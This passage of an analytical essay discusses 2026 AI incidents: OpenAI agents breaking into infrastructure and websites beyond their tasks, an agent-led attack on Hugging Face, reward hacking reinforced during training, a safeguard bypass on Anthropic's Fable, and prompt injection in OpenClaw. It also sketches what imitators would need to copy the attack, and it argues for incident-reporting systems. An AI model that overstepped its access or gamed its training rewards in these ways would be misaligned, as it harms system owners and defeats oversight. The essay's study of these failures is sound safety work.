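| Slowdown letter | The signatories acted after the attack | Years of campaigning | Probably brought it forward |

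### Signs that people were getting used to the risk

Companies kept releasing new models while they talked about slowing down. Gangwar describes OpenAI as releasing them "at breakneck speed", with three versions of GPT-6 in September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to *AI #195* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), so the cancelled release delayed customers very little. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or giving them to selected partners first, but "neither is stopping".

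A company that keeps selling its agents after an exploit may still have heeded the warning by fixing how it tests them. OpenAI ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold. This defence is weaker for the agents that broke into websites while looking up ordinary statistics, because nobody had set them a hacking task.

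OpenAI's handling of other incidents is more worrying. According to California's complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. The rest couldn't warn anyone outside the company, and if staff see many such incidents, they may come to regard them as routine. The Next Web also reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for its safety policy, which the company described as streamlining.

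Governments have left much of this to the companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for advanced models had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Officials showed companies the final version in early August, after the attack, but did not let them photograph it.

A policy can also weaken as people adapt it to new circumstances. OpenAI is rewriting its safety policy just as its models approach the policy's highest danger level. The changes announced so far mostly add requirements, so it would be unfair to compare them to how NASA redefined acceptable damage in Vaughan's account. The comparison would become fair if OpenAI responded to its next serious incident with a shorter pause and a higher threshold for alarm.

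### Imitation

People may also learn from the incidents how to use agents in deliberate attacks. OpenAI warned in August that "others may also use them deliberately" once comparable models became widely available, and it expected open-source models to reach that level soon. This was a forecast, and OpenAI did not name anyone who had copied the attack. But the history of worms suggests that imitation can be quick. In 2010, people took about three hours to turn coloured text on Twitter into a self-spreading worm.

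Imitators of the Hugging Face attack would need capable agents and enough computing power to run hundreds of them, but not its exact exploits, most of which defenders can block. It would be more useful to them to know that agents working together can find new exploits and share them. Software patches can't remove that knowledge, and defenders need it as much as attackers do.

Agents can also repeat behaviour without a person copying it. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, and that training then reinforced it. If a company doesn't notice that a break-in earned a high score, its next model may be more likely to try one.

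A few malicious imitators could raise the risk by as much as a run of harmless incidents had lowered the estimate. In the earlier example, ten harmless incidents reduced the estimated chance of serious harm in the next incident from 5.5% to 3.5%. Suppose one future incident in twenty is a deliberate attack, and half of those attacks do serious harm. The chance is then 0.95 × 3.5% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 5.8%, slightly above the original 5.5%.

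### When a harmless exploit works as a warning

A demonstration in June 2026 drew a faster response than most of the incidents. Kahn and Forlini report that Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's public version of Mythos. The government imposed export controls on both models, which forced Anthropic to switch them off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading such weaknesses.

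The demonstration worked because Anthropic owned the model, could fix it and was losing business until it did. Earlier cases suggest that demonstrations work under much the same conditions, although none of these seems to be enough on its own.

| Case | Who could see a cost? | Who owned the problem? | Was there an affordable fix? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Thousands of sites and DARPA | Nobody for the whole Internet | A coordinator was cheap, patches less so | CERT within weeks, some patches much later |
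| Samy worm, 2005 | MySpace, which had to close | MySpace | Yes | A repair the same night |
| Fable's safeguards, 2026 | Anthropic, which had to withdraw the model | Anthropic | Yes | Stronger safeguards within two weeks |
| Messages on DseWiki, 2026 | Mainly the volunteers who ran the wiki | OpenAI, but the volunteers did not know that | Yes | Little in public until researchers traced the messages |
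| Prompt injection in OpenClaw | Few owners | Model makers, OpenClaw's developers and each agent's owner | Yes, but it was inconvenient | Few signs that owners used the strongest control |

A visible loss matters most when it falls on someone who can act. The wiki's moderator lost hours of work but had no power over OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI lost nothing. In June, the government made Anthropic bear a loss for a harmless weakness that the company could repair. A regulator or a large customer could do the same without waiting for an attack.

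People also have to agree on what the exploit proved. After the attack on Hugging Face, people who all took it seriously drew conflicting conclusions. Some experts wanted stronger controls outside the models, and others wanted mandatory audits. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for open models without restrictions, because his staff had turned to a Chinese model after American models refused to help them analyze the attack. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead.

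The remaining condition is that somebody collects reports and passes them on. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood the same kind of instruction and crashed into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for reporting near misses.

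The United States has no equivalent for AI. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A company could therefore have repeated incidents like the one at Hugging Face without having to report any of them. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied against it. The European Union requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but this may still leave out near misses.
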